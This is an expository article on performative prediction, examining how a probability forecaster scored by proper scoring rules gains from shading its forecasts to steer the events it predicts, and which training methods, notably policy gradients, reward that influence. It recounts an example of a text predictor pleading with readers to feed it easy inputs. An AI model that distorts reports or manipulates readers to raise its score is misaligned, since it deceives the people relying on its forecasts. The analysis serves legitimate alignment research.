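# Marginal and All-or-Nothing Influence of a Forecast on Its Outcome

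## How a scored forecaster can affect its own score

A probability forecast can change the event it describes. Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance that a certain bank will suffer a run within the month, with so many depositors withdrawing money at once that the bank cannot pay them all. Nearly all depositors who read a figure of 5% leave their money in the bank, but at 40% a few withdraw it, and each withdrawal makes a run a little more likely. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use this case in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, with an AI system as the newspaper's forecaster. If someone then trains that system on how well its probabilities match what happens, its output is both the forecast being scored and a cause of the event it is scored against.

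How much one published number matters depends on who reads it and what they do next. *Bank Failures* (2026), a review of why banks fail, reports that runs before the era of deposit insurance mostly brought down banks that were already insolvent. One reason it gives for why runs seldom cause solvent banks to fail is that depositors are inattentive. The effect of a newspaper's forecast is therefore probably small but not zero, and the dispute here is about what training does with a small effect.

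### Response curves and fixed points

The response curve f(p) gives the probability of the event when the forecast is p. Its slope at p, called the influence slope α, is the change in the event's probability per unit change in the forecast. If nobody reads the forecast, f is flat and α is zero. A positive α makes forecasts partly self-fulfilling, and a negative α makes them partly self-defeating. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives an example of each. A lender that rates an applicant as risky charges more interest, which makes default more likely. A hospital that flags a patient as likely to return arranges follow-up care, which makes the return less likely.

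In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would set off activity that altered the outcome. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) named one half of the phenomenon and also used a bank as its example, in which a false belief that the bank is failing leads to withdrawals that make it fail. A formal reply to Morgenstern came in 1954 from Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and from Herbert Simon, who studied how election forecasts draw voters towards the likely winner or loser. They showed that whenever f is continuous, there is a forecast that stays correct after publication, which is a fixed point, f(p) = p.

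*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the proof with a drawing. A square has forecasts along the bottom and resulting probabilities up the side, with a diagonal marking where the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square must touch the diagonal somewhere.

If the probability of an outcome jumps as the forecast changes, there may be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised case in which policy makers impose social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many Covid-19 infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. Every forecast up to one half then leads to many infections for certain, and every forecast above it leads to few, so no forecast is correct.

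In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues introduced the subject to machine learning as performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they are meant to predict. Their framework distinguishes a stable model, which fits the data its own deployment produces, from an optimal model, which has the lowest error when its effect on the data is taken into account. For a single probability under a suitable score, the stable forecasts are the fixed points, but the optimal forecast is often not one of them.

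### Two ways to a better score

The Brier reward is minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.3 earns −0.49 if the run happens and −0.09 if it does not. When the event has a probability q that the forecast cannot affect, the expected reward is

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

Only the first term contains p, and it reaches its maximum of zero when p = q. Reporting the honest probability therefore gives the highest score on average. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

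Developers already train language models this way. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a publicly available model, to search dated news articles and report probabilities on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The negative Brier score was the main part of the reward. The model's Brier score on the Forecast-Dojo benchmark fell from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better). Every training question had already resolved, so no forecast could affect its event and α was zero. If a forecaster instead learns from open questions while people read its answers, its forecasts could affect the events.

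For such a forecaster, f(p) takes the place of q:

−(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The second term now also depends on the forecast. It is lowest, at −0.25, when the event's probability is 0.5, and rises to zero as that probability approaches 0 or 1. A forecaster can score higher by matching the event's probability more closely or by making the event easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these mechanisms learning and steering, respectively.

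Suppose 30% is a fixed point for the bank, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the probability of a run by a tenth of a point (α = 0.1). A forecast of 30% scores −0.21 on average. A forecast of 27.5% calms a few readers and lowers the probability of a run to 29.75%. It has the best average score available, −0.2095, even though it is wrong by more than two points. The gain is tiny, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such a gap between forecast and probability is typical: for a smooth response curve chosen at random, under mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is almost never a fixed point.

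So the incentive exists. Whether training ever finds it is a separate matter, and the answer may depend on the shape of f.

### Slopes and jumps

An election forecast plausibly has marginal influence, meaning that each small change in the forecast shifts the outcome's probability slightly and smoothly. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) lists the effect of election predictions on turnout among its standard examples. If a polling site raises its estimate of the favourite's chance of winning from 70% to 71%, a handful of supporters might decide that the race is safe and stay at home, lowering the favourite's true chance by a few hundredths of a percentage point. The higher estimate could also raise the favourite's true chance. According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, public odds tend to be self-defeating when a seemingly inevitable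 result keeps the favoured side at home or spurs the trailing side to act, and self-fulfilling under other conditions.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives two formulas for this kind of influence. In the first, the probability moves towards the forecast according to f(p) = αp + (1 − α)q, where q is what the probability would have been anyway, so the slope is α at every forecast. The second describes complacent voters: the closer the forecast is to 0 or 1, the more it pulls the true probability back towards one half. The slope under this formula varies smoothly with the forecast. If the favourite's underlying chance is 60%, the slope is zero at a forecast of 50% and −0.32 at a forecast of 90%.

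All-or-nothing influence appears only when the output crosses a threshold or contains a particular rare action. The social-distancing rule has a threshold, so moving the forecast from 49% to 51% changes the outcome, but moving it from 20% to 40% does not. *self supervised learning and manipulative predictions*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, gives an example of a rare action. A system whose job is to predict missing text instead outputs a plea saying that it is trapped in a GPU, the chip that runs it, and will be tortured unless the reader gives it the input 0. If the reader complies, the next inputs are a string of zeros, which are easy to predict. Without the request for zeros, the plea fails to produce this result, however moving the rest of it is. Changing one ordinary output to another does not affect the outcome, so training has no slope to follow.

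### How training changes a forecaster

In supervised training, a program compares the model's forecast with the recorded outcome, calculates which small change to each of the model's parameters would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. This calculation treats the outcome as a fixed number, even if the forecast helped cause it. Training that treats outcomes this way is called stop-gradient training.

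In policy gradient training, the model makes several sampled attempts at a question, called rollouts, each ending in a forecast. The training program compares each rollout's reward with a baseline, commonly the average reward, and adjusts the model's parameters so that rollouts above the baseline become more likely and those below it less likely. The adjustment depends on how much reward followed a rollout, regardless of why. *AlphaBet* uses a method of this family.

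Learning by trial and error requires exploration, which in reinforcement learning generally means taking actions that are probably not the best ones in order to find out what they lead to. Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024) point out in *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* that the term is looser for policy gradients, where exploration and exploitation are often hard to tell apart because both come from the same random sampling. There, exploration usually means that the model must keep sampling every action in every situation. The usual sampling methods, including draws from a normal distribution, do not guarantee enough randomness for this.

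A very simple model is enough to study the problem. It draws each forecast from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the spread. If μ is 0.30 and σ is 0.05, about two forecasts in three fall between 25% and 35%. During training, a forecast of 33% raises μ if it beats the baseline and lowers μ if it falls short. These parameters only summarise the scatter in a language model's forecasts, which arises because the model's written reasoning differs from one rollout to the next. The normal distribution is a poor summary near 0 and 1, where it would produce some impossible forecasts.

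### The exploration argument and the objection to it

The exploration argument holds that a trained forecaster cannot learn to steer outcomes unless it first samples a steering action by chance. In steps:

1. A policy gradient strengthens only what the model has actually sampled, along with whatever resembles it.
2. Steering an event takes an output very unlike a sincere forecast, such as a threat, a plea or a hidden instruction.
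3. A model that gives sincere forecasts almost never produces such an output by accident.
4. So training has nothing to strengthen, and steering does not develop.

This is a good argument. If the effective message turns up once in a billion rollouts and training lasts for ten million, the chance that it ever appears is about 1%. The model also cannot build the message piece by piece, because a partial plea persuades nobody and is a poor forecast. A commenter on *self supervised learning and manipulative predictions* similarly argues that a plea from a text predictor lowers accuracy where it occurs, so gradient descent pushes against it even if it would make later text easier to predict. Variety also tends to shrink as the model settles into what has worked, so a message that did not appear early in training is even less likely to appear later. The existence of a higher-scoring policy does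 not guarantee that training will find it. Theorems that promise to find the best policy typically assume endless sampling of every action, which no real training run provides. Even *Predicting perverse donors*, a forum post that warns of a gradual route to manipulation, grants that a predictor with a long record of ordinary stock-market forecasts would be unlikely to suddenly produce a highly manipulative one.

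The objection is to the claim that steering requires an unusual output. If f is smooth and its slope is not zero, every ordinary forecast steers the outcome a little, and two ordinary forecasts steer it by different amounts. In the bank example, where the fixed point is 30% and α = 0.1, the simple model would routinely sample forecasts of 27% and 33%. If readers ignored the newspaper, both would miss by three percentage points and score −0.2109 on average. With the influence included, 27% scores −0.2095 on average and 33% scores −0.2119. Ordinary variation between rollouts therefore produces a difference in expected reward that comes entirely from influence on the event, and a policy gradient makes higher-scoring outputs more likely whatever the source of their advantage.

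Work on performative prediction gives this some support. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods that change the current model slightly, observe the error after deployment, and move in the direction that lowers it. These methods need no large jumps unless the error has several separate low points. Global exploration then becomes necessary, because small steps can end at a low point that isn't the lowest. As for the size of the slopes in practice, Hardt (2026) argues in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that the influence of real deployed models is "a first-order term" and not just an approximation error. However, one forecaster's effect on one bank's depositors may be far weaker than a recommendation system's effect on what its users watch.

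There are several replies to the exploration argument. The difference between −0.2095 and −0.2119 is tiny compared with the variation from a single event, since a 27% forecast earns −0.07 if the event doesn't happen and −0.53 if it does. The comparison also assumes that each forecast reached readers before its own event, which isn't true of every training method. And shading a forecast from 30% down to 27.5% is very different from writing threats to depositors. It remains unsettled whether training would respond to such a small difference in reward, and whether that would lead to anything beyond forecasts that are a couple of points off.

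## Splitting the training gradient into accuracy and influence

In the bank example, lowering the forecast from 30% to 27.5% raises the average score by 0.0005. The derivative of the expected reward shows how strong the incentive to lower the forecast is and at what forecast it disappears.

With each outcome's Brier reward weighted by its probability, the expected reward is

R(p) = −f(p)(1 − p)² − (1 − f(p))p².

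When the brackets are multiplied out, the two terms containing f(p)p² cancel, which leaves

R(p) = −p² + (2p − 1)f(p).

The derivative of −p² is −2p. By the product rule, the derivative of (2p − 1)f(p) is 2f(p) + (2p − 1)f'(p). Adding them gives

R'(p) = 2(f(p) − p) + (2p − 1)f'(p).

The accuracy part, 2(f(p) − p), moves the forecast towards the event's current probability. It is positive when the forecast is too low, negative when it is too high and zero at a fixed point. If nobody read the forecast, this part would be the whole gradient. The influence part, (2p − 1)f'(p), comes from the forecast's effect on the event.

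### The forecaster's stake in the event

A forecast of 70% scores −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it does not. The difference is 0.4, which equals 2p − 1. After forecasting 70%, the forecaster therefore benefits if the event happens, like someone who has bet on it, and each extra percentage point of event probability raises the average score by 0.004. The slope f'(p) is how much the event's probability changes per unit increase in the forecast. At a forecast of 50%, both outcomes score −0.25, so the forecaster has no stake in which one happens and the influence part is zero.

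The stake favours the event when the forecast is above one half and favours the event not happening when the forecast is below one half. If the slope is positive, the influence part therefore pushes the forecast away from one half, which moves the event's probability in the same direction. This improves the score because forecasts score better on events whose probability is close to zero or one.

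A negative slope reverses the effect on the forecast but not the effect on the event's probability. Suppose an election favourite has a 70% chance of winning when the published forecast is 70%, and each extra point in the forecast lowers that chance by a tenth of a point because some supporters stay at home. The best-scoring report is then about 68.3%, which is closer to one half than 70% is, but publishing it raises the favourite's chance to about 70.2%, further from one half.

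The stake depends on the reported number, not on the event's real probability. A forecaster that reports 60% for an event with a 45% chance gains if the event becomes more likely, even though that moves the event closer to an even chance. So the influence part also rewards changing the world to match a mistaken forecast.

When influence is all-or-nothing, the influence part of the gradient is zero at almost every forecast, however large the jump at the threshold. Marginal influence makes it nonzero at every forecast where the slope is nonzero, except 50%.

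### The same split under other scores

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for any differentiable proper scoring rule. Let G(p) be the average score of an honest forecast when the event's probability is p, and let g(p) be the slope of G. Reporting p when the probability is really q earns G(p) + g(p)(q − p) on average, which is the height at q of the line touching G at p. Putting f(p) in place of q and differentiating gives

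g'(p)(f(p) − p) + f'(p)g(p).

Here g(p) is the stake, and g'(p) measures how sharply the rule punishes a small misreport. For the Brier reward, G(p) = −p(1 − p), so g(p) = 2p − 1 and g'(p) = 2, which returns the formula above. With more than two outcomes, p and f(p) become lists of probabilities and the derivatives become matrices, written Dg and Df:

∇S(p, f(p)) = Dg(p)ᵀ(f(p) − p) + Df(p)ᵀg(p).

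The other common choice is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Language models learn to predict text by maximising it. Its stake is ln(p/(1 − p)) and its punishment factor is 1/(p(1 − p)), which grows without limit as the forecast approaches 0 or 1. It therefore penalises extreme overstatement much more heavily than the Brier reward does.

*Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split for any model whose deployment changes its own data. One example is a seller choosing profit margins. If sales stayed the same, a higher margin would always earn more, but raising the margin reduces sales, and a seller who ignores that will raise prices too far. The seller does not know in advance how buyers will react, so the paper's algorithm deploys slightly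 altered versions of the model and measures how the data change. Estimating the influence part for a forecaster similarly requires outcomes that followed different forecasts.

### A worked example

Take a straight response curve with its fixed point at 70%: f(p) = 0.7 + α(p − 0.7). The gradient becomes

R'(p) = 2(1 − α)(0.7 − p) + α(2p − 1).

Setting this to zero gives the best report for slopes below one half:

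p = 0.7 + 0.2α/(1 − 2α),

capped at 1. The 0.2 is the distance from the fixed point to one half.

| Slope α | Best report | Event's true probability | Gain in average score over reporting 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.704 | 0.7001 | 0.00002 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.7025 | 0.0005 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.009 |
| 0.375 | 1 | 0.8125 | 0.0225 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.09 |

At α = 0.1, a forecaster reporting 70% has an accuracy part of zero and an influence part of 0.04, so the gradient points upwards. As the forecast rises, it exceeds the event's probability, and the accuracy part becomes negative. At 72.5% the accuracy part is −0.045 and the influence part is +0.045, so they cancel and the forecast stops rising.

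A decomposition from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner splits the effect of the same move into two steps. First, the forecast rises from 70% to 72.5% while the event's probability stays at 70%, which worsens the expected score by 0.000625. Then the event's probability rises to 70.25%, which improves the expected score by 0.001125, for a net gain of 0.0005.

For small slopes, the distortion is roughly proportional to α and the gain from it to α². This is why both are so small in the top row of the table, where an event with a 70% chance gets a forecast of 70.4% and the gain is 0.00002 points.

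When α is 0.375 or higher, the best report is 100%. At α = 0.375, the forecaster therefore reports certainty even though the event still has almost a one-in-five chance of not happening. Under the logarithmic score, 100% would never be the best report for such an event, because the penalty is infinite if the event doesn't happen. The best report under that score at the same slope is about 83%, and the event then has a 75% chance of happening. At α = 0.1 the best reports under the two rules are nearly the same (72.1% for the logarithmic score and 72.5% for the other).

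Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the expected loss is convex, so it has no separate valleys, if influence stays below a certain strength. For the Brier score and a straight response curve, the limit is a slope of α = 0.5. Above that, the average score can have two peaks. With α = 0.6 in the worked example, the average score is lowest at a forecast of 10% and improves in both directions from there. Small improving steps from 20% lead up to 100%, where the average score is −0.12, but from 5% they lead down to 0%, where it is −0.28.

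### Why the best report is almost never honest

At a fixed point the accuracy part is zero, so only (2p − 1)f'(p) remains. A fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can therefore be the best report only if it is exactly one half or the response curve is flat there. For a randomly drawn smooth curve, each of these conditions has probability zero, which is the reasoning behind the theorem that optimal reports are almost never fixed points.

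The theorem doesn't give the size of the error, which may be far too small to matter. It also assumes away the most common exception, a forecast that nobody acts on, for which the curve is exactly flat. But the result doesn't depend on the Brier score. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one that only an honest forecast maximises when it has no influence) and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, some response curve makes a different report score higher than the fixed point. This holds even when that fixed point is the only one and the curve's slope is below 1 everywhere.

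### How far the best report can stray

At the best report the two parts of the gradient cancel. For a yes/no event and a report strictly between 0 and 1, this means

p − f(p) = f'(p)g(p)/g'(p).

The error equals the slope times the stake, divided by the punishment factor. Theorem 3 of Oesterheld and colleagues gives a corresponding bound that also covers reports of 0 or 1 and events with many outcomes. Under the Brier score, the stake divided by the punishment factor, g/g', is p − ½, which is at most ½ in absolute value. If the slope is at most L in absolute value, the best report is within L/2 of the event's true probability. The error is then at most one percentage point when L is 0.02, and at most five when L is 0.1. Under the logarithmic score, the maximum error is about 0.22L.

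Theorem 4 assumes that L is below 1, which guarantees a single fixed point, and bounds the distance from the best report to that point. The event's probability is at most L times as far from the fixed point as the report is, so the gap between the report and the probability is at least 1 − L times the report's distance from the fixed point. Theorem 3 bounds this gap, and dividing its bound by 1 − L gives the bound on the distance. Under the Brier score this is L/(2(1 − L)), or about 5.6 percentage points for L = 0.1.

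This second bound becomes useless as L approaches 1, because a forecast can then be nearly accurate even though it has greatly changed the event's probability. For example, if a curve's only fixed point is 80% and it falls by 0.97 points for every point the forecast drops below that, a forecast of 0% brings the event's probability down to 2.4%. That forecast scores −0.024 on average, whereas the honest 80% scores −0.16. The forecaster has moved the event's probability by almost 78 points while misstating it by less than three. A small error in the published number is therefore evidence of small influence only if the slope is known to be small.

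### Two outcomes and three

The error depends on g/g', so for yes/no events a different scoring rule can shrink it. Theorem 5 uses a rule with stake g(p) = e^(Kp), which makes g/g' equal to 1/K at every forecast and the error at most L/K. A large enough K makes the error arbitrarily small.

Keeping the error small requires a score that penalises misreports very unevenly. To keep the error within one percentage point when L = 0.1, K must be 10, and a small misreport near 90% is then penalised about 3,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near 10%. To keep it within a tenth of a point, K must be 100, and the factor exceeds 10³⁴. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this exponential unevenness, and note that a model trained on one may predict badly wherever the stakes are low. The rule limits the error but still leaves the forecaster with a reason to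 influence the event. Because the stake is always positive, the highest fixed point scores best when there are several.

Even this remedy fails when there are three or more outcomes. By Theorem 7, for any proper scoring rule, some response curve within the limit L makes every optimal report wrong by more than a certain amount, which shrinks only in proportion to L. The proof represents forecasts as points in a triangle, with contour lines joining honest forecasts that earn the same average score. The stake hardly changes along a short stretch of contour, so moving the report along it loses little score relative to the stake. The proof then uses a response curve that turns this sideways movement into a shift of the true probabilities towards a higher score. A yes/no forecast can only move up or down, so it has no such sideways direction. The proof's lower bound on the error is small, about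 0.013 times L when L is small, so it rules out a perfect rule but doesn't show that the remaining error has to be large.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes another remedy, which is to score only an estimate of the squared gap (p − f(p))² and leave out the f(p)(1 − f(p)) term that rewards predictable events. Any correct forecast then earns the maximum score, so a forecaster has no reason to prefer a predictable event to an unpredictable one. For a yes/no event, the estimate requires at least two outcomes under the same forecast. This is feasible for loan applicants, but not for whether a particular bank suffers a run this month, which has only one outcome.

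### Errors in simulated cases

Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated optimal Brier reports numerically. For yes/no events with straight response curves, they varied the slope from 0 to 1 and moved the fixed point across its whole range. Up to a slope of one half, the largest error they found matched the theoretical limit. At steeper slopes, the largest error fell, because the report cannot go below 0 or above 1 and the event follows the forecast more closely.

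For events with five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear response functions, each specifying how the five true probabilities depend on the five reported ones. They abandoned 52 that took longer than two minutes to solve, leaving 948. They measured inaccuracy as the straight-line distance between the list of reported probabilities and the list of true ones. The mean inaccuracy was 0.100 and the median was 0.076, with half the cases between 0.042 and 0.138. An inaccuracy of 0.100 could mean overstating one outcome by nine percentage points and understating each of the other four by a little over two.

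Those errors are substantial, but they come from worlds in which forecasts have a great deal of power. A fair measure of that power is the largest factor by which a change in the forecast carries over to the true probabilities. The authors' regression line for the 948 cases implies an average of about 0.56, compared with 0.1 in the bank example. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about weak influence. They do show that power is not the only factor in inaccuracy, which correlated more strongly with how far the fixed point lay from an even spread across the five outcomes (0.41) than with the strength of influence (0.31). The worked example is similar, since its distortion is proportional to the fixed point's distance from one half.

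### What a small slope pays for

The objection to the exploration argument is right about the gradient. If a forecast has marginal influence, the expected score almost always contains a term that rewards using that influence, and this term appears without any rare output. But when the slope is small, the term rewards only a small distortion. If the slope stays below 0.02, the report with the best expected Brier score for a yes/no event is within one percentage point of the true probability. Beyond that, the loss in accuracy outweighs any further gain from influence. This calculation does not reward a forecaster for moving from a slightly distorted number to a threat, because f describes only what happens when the number changes.

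All of these theorems and simulations describe optimal reports, chosen by a forecaster that already knows its response curve. They do not describe what training finds. The formula that Oesterheld and colleagues give for their bank-run example shows how far apart the two can be:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

It has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the Brier reward, the best forecast is 100%, which makes a run 94.6% likely and gives an average reward of −0.054. The average reward has a second, lower peak of −0.078 at a forecast of about 3%, where the chance of a run is about 8%. A forecaster that starts at 10% and follows the full gradient in small steps ends at 3%. To reach 100%, it would have to pass through a long range of forecasts with worse rewards, the worst being near 52%. Even the small move from 10% to 3% requires the influence part of the gradient, which stop-gradient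 training leaves out.

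## Which training methods respond to influence

Suppose the newspaper publishes 30% and the bank then suffers a run. A supervised update uses the derivative of the Brier reward with the outcome held at 1. In general that derivative is 2(y − p), where y is the recorded outcome, so a run pushes a 30% forecast up by 1.4 and a quiet month pushes it down by 0.6, each multiplied by a small step size. When the published forecast is p, a run follows with probability f(p), and the average push is

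f(p) × 2(1 − p) + (1 − f(p)) × 2(0 − p) = 2(f(p) − p).

This is only the accuracy part. The forecast may well have helped cause the run, and its influence affects how often the upward push occurs. But neither push contains information about how that frequency would change under a different forecast.

The influence part appears if the averaging comes before the derivative. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as placing the gradient outside the expectation over outcomes, so that the outcome probabilities are functions of the forecast, rather than inside it, where they are constants. A training method responds to influence if its average update equals the outside gradient, and it is not always obvious from the code whether it does.

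### Where supervised updates lead

In a forum post about AI systems that only make predictions, Treutlein and Hudson show that the average update in supervised training contains only the accuracy part under any differentiable proper scoring rule. They also prove that training that starts near a fixed point converges to it if the steps are small enough, the response curve's slope at that point is below 1, and g' is positive.

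The bank-run curve with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90% has slopes of 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64 at those points. On average, supervised updates therefore move a forecast to 10% if it starts below 60%, and to 90% if it starts above 60%. Only the starting point determines whether the bank ends up with a small or large chance of a run.

Real updates use single outcomes, which are noisy. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues prove in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that such updates still converge to a stable model if the loss is suitably curved and influence is weak enough. For a Brier-scored probability, their condition amounts to a slope between −1 and 1. The updates converge to the same model whether the developer releases a new version after every data point or only after many. In their experiments, releasing after every point generally worked better when influence was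 weak, and waiting worked better when it was strong.

In one of their examples, dropping the influence part does not worsen the score. An app predicts how long a trip will take, and predicting a fast trip attracts drivers who slow traffic. The stable prediction is also the best-scoring one, because the app's influence changes the trip's duration without making it harder to predict. A yes/no event does not generally work this way, because its probability also determines how uncertain it is.

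Supervised updates behave differently when influence has a threshold. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it, so no forecast is correct. The average push on the forecast is +0.4 just below the cutoff and −1.0 just above it. The forecast therefore keeps crossing 70%, and the pushes balance if it spends about five sevenths of its time below. 70% of these patients then die, which matches the average forecast, but each forecast is badly wrong because the patient's real risk is either 90% or 20%.

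Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, study no-regret learners, whose average loss comes to match that of the best single model in hindsight. Gradient descent is one under standard conditions. They prove that a model drawn at random from the sequence such a learner produces is approximately stable, however people respond to the models, even if their response jumps at a threshold. This definition of regret takes the recorded outcomes as given, just as a supervised update does. A 2022 paper by Jagadeesan and colleagues instead measures regret against the outcomes that other forecasts would have produced. Under that definition, a learner has no regret only if it approaches the best-scoring forecast.

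### One sampled forecast and one outcome

A language model usually writes its forecast as text after some reasoning, and a score has no derivative with respect to a written word. This is a common reason for using policy gradients. Take the simple model that draws a forecast p from a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ. The newspaper publishes p, and the event then happens with probability f(p). With one rollout and one outcome, the update to μ is

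(r − b)(p − μ)/σ²,

where r is the Brier reward and b is the baseline. The factor (p − μ)/σ² is the derivative, with respect to μ, of the log-density of drawing p.

The average update takes three steps to work out:

1. Hold p fixed and average over the outcome. Readers saw p before the event, so r averages to R(p) = −p² + (2p − 1)f(p), the full expected reward with influence included.
2. Average over the draws of p. A baseline that does not depend on the draw drops out, because p − μ averages to zero. This leaves the average of R(p)(p − μ)/σ².
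3. Integrate by parts. For a normal distribution and a smooth R, this average equals the average of R'(p).

The result is

average update = average of [2(f(p) − p) + (2p − 1)f'(p)],

taken over the forecasts that the model samples. Both parts of the gradient survive. The training program contains no formula for f and never differentiates it. It doesn't need to, because μ can affect the event only through the forecast that was drawn, and the update already accounts for how μ changes the chance of drawing each forecast.

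In the original bank example, with a fixed point at 30% and α = 0.1, the average supervised update at a forecast of 30% is zero. The average policy gradient update there is −0.04, because the average reward falls by 0.0024 as the forecast rises from 27% to 33%, and 0.0024 divided by 0.06 is 0.04. Supervised training therefore keeps the forecast at 30%, while policy gradient training moves the mean forecast down to 27.5%.

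*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to route court documents, applying proper scoring rules directly to its probabilities. The paper says that with known labels this reaches the same optimum as a policy gradient, without the variance. That holds when the labels do not depend on the model's output. When people read a forecast before the event, the two methods have different optima, and a developer who replaces one with the other to save computation also changes whether training rewards influence.

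The derivation also covers the case where the event's probability jumps by J when the forecast passes a threshold τ. The average update then gains a term equal to J(2τ − 1) times the density of sampled forecasts at τ. In the intensive care example this term is −0.28 times the density, which pushes the forecast down, away from the cutoff. With a spread of five percentage points, the mean settles at about 61%. Only about 4% of these patients then get the extra care, and about 87% die, compared with 70% under supervised updates. As the spread shrinks, the result approaches Hudson's best-scoring forecast of exactly 70%, at which nobody gets the extra care and 90% die.

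Exploration affects the jump term through its density factor. A threshold eight spreads away from the mean contributes practically nothing, because the model almost never samples a forecast near it. In the intensive care unit, the accuracy part of the update moves the forecast to the cutoff anyway, but in other cases the forecast might never get close to the threshold. The slope term has no density factor, so the average update includes the influence part whenever the spread is above zero. For marginal influence, the exploration argument therefore fails at this step, at least on average, though a narrow spread makes single updates noisier.

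### Learning the values or the slope

Some reinforcement learning methods estimate the average reward of each possible output and then choose the output with the highest estimate. If a developer trains these estimates on randomly sampled forecasts and the outcomes that followed them, they converge to each forecast's average score, including the effect of the forecast on the outcome. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, the method then chooses the best-scoring forecast, not a fixed point. Once an outcome is known, a program can also calculate what every other forecast would have scored against it. Training on these calculated scores gives the developer many more examples, but the estimates no longer account for each forecast's influence, because the outcome followed only the forecast that readers saw.

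*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) introduces performative gradient descent, an algorithm designed to recover the influence part of the gradient. It begins with a few ordinary updates that ignore influence. Because each update changes the model, and each model produces its own data, the algorithm can compare how far the data moved with how far the model moved. For a single forecast, it estimates the slope as the change in event frequency divided by the change in the forecast. The algorithm then adds the resulting influence term to the usual gradient. It doesn't need unusual outputs because it uses the small changes that training makes anyway.

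Errors in the measured frequencies distort the slope estimate more when successive models are close together, and curvature in the response distorts it when they are far apart. To avoid fitting noise, the method also needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, so it can't be used directly on a language model with billions of parameters. In Izzo and colleagues' tests on simulated data, the method reduced the loss by roughly 9% compared with ordinary gradient updates for a spam filter that spammers try to evade, and by more than a factor of ten for a regression problem with strong feedback.

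Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) later extended the idea to populations that take time to adapt, in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends it to finding the optimal policy for agents whose behaviour changes the rules of their environment.

The bank-run curve with three fixed points shows how much the training method can matter. Each cell gives the final forecast and, in brackets, the resulting chance of a run. The policy gradient column assumes a narrow spread, and the last column assumes the developer has sampled forecasts across the whole range.

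| Starting forecast | Supervised updates | Policy gradient | Highest learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% (10%) | about 3% (8%) | 100% (95%) |
| 55% | 10% (10%) | close to 100% (95%) | 100% (95%) |
| 65% | 90% (90%) | close to 100% (95%) | 100% (95%) |

Starting from a forecast of 55%, supervised updates end with a fairly safe bank and a policy gradient ends with a nearly certain run, even though the scoring rule and the readers are the same. Forecasts have far more influence on this curve than a newspaper's are likely to have, so the size of the gap is not a prediction. Starting from 10%, the policy gradient stops at the lower peak near 3%. Learned values lead to 100% even from there, but only because the developer sampled forecasts above the range where scores are worse.

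### Publishing a probability or a single answer

In the derivation, the model sampled a number and readers saw that number. A model can instead assign a probability p to "yes" and sample an answer, "yes" or "no", receiving a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The influence that a policy gradient responds to then depends on what readers see.

Suppose depositors see only the model's answer, and the chance of a bank run is 65% after a published "yes" and 40% after a published "no". "Yes" is then right 65% of the time and "no" 60% of the time, so training makes "yes" more likely. Suppose also that the chance of a run would have been 45% without any announcement. "No" would then have been the better guess if the forecast had no influence, and "yes" is right more often only because publishing it frightens depositors. This influence is a jump between two outputs, but training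 responds to it easily because the model samples both answers often.

If readers instead see the probability p, and the training program privately samples an answer from it to calculate the reward, the event has probability f(p) whichever answer the program draws. The average update is 2f(p) − 1. The true derivative of the average reward pf(p) + (1 − p)(1 − f(p)) is

2f(p) − 1 + (2p − 1)f'(p).

The missing term is the influence part, in the same form as under the Brier reward. Here a policy gradient behaves like a stop-gradient method, because the sampled answer contains no record of the probability that moved the readers. (The reward is not a proper one, so training pushes p towards 0 or 1 even if nobody reads it.)

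A policy gradient responds only to influence that passes through the sampled output. When a language model publishes its whole rollout, that output includes the wording as well as the number, so the gradient also responds to the wording's effect on readers.

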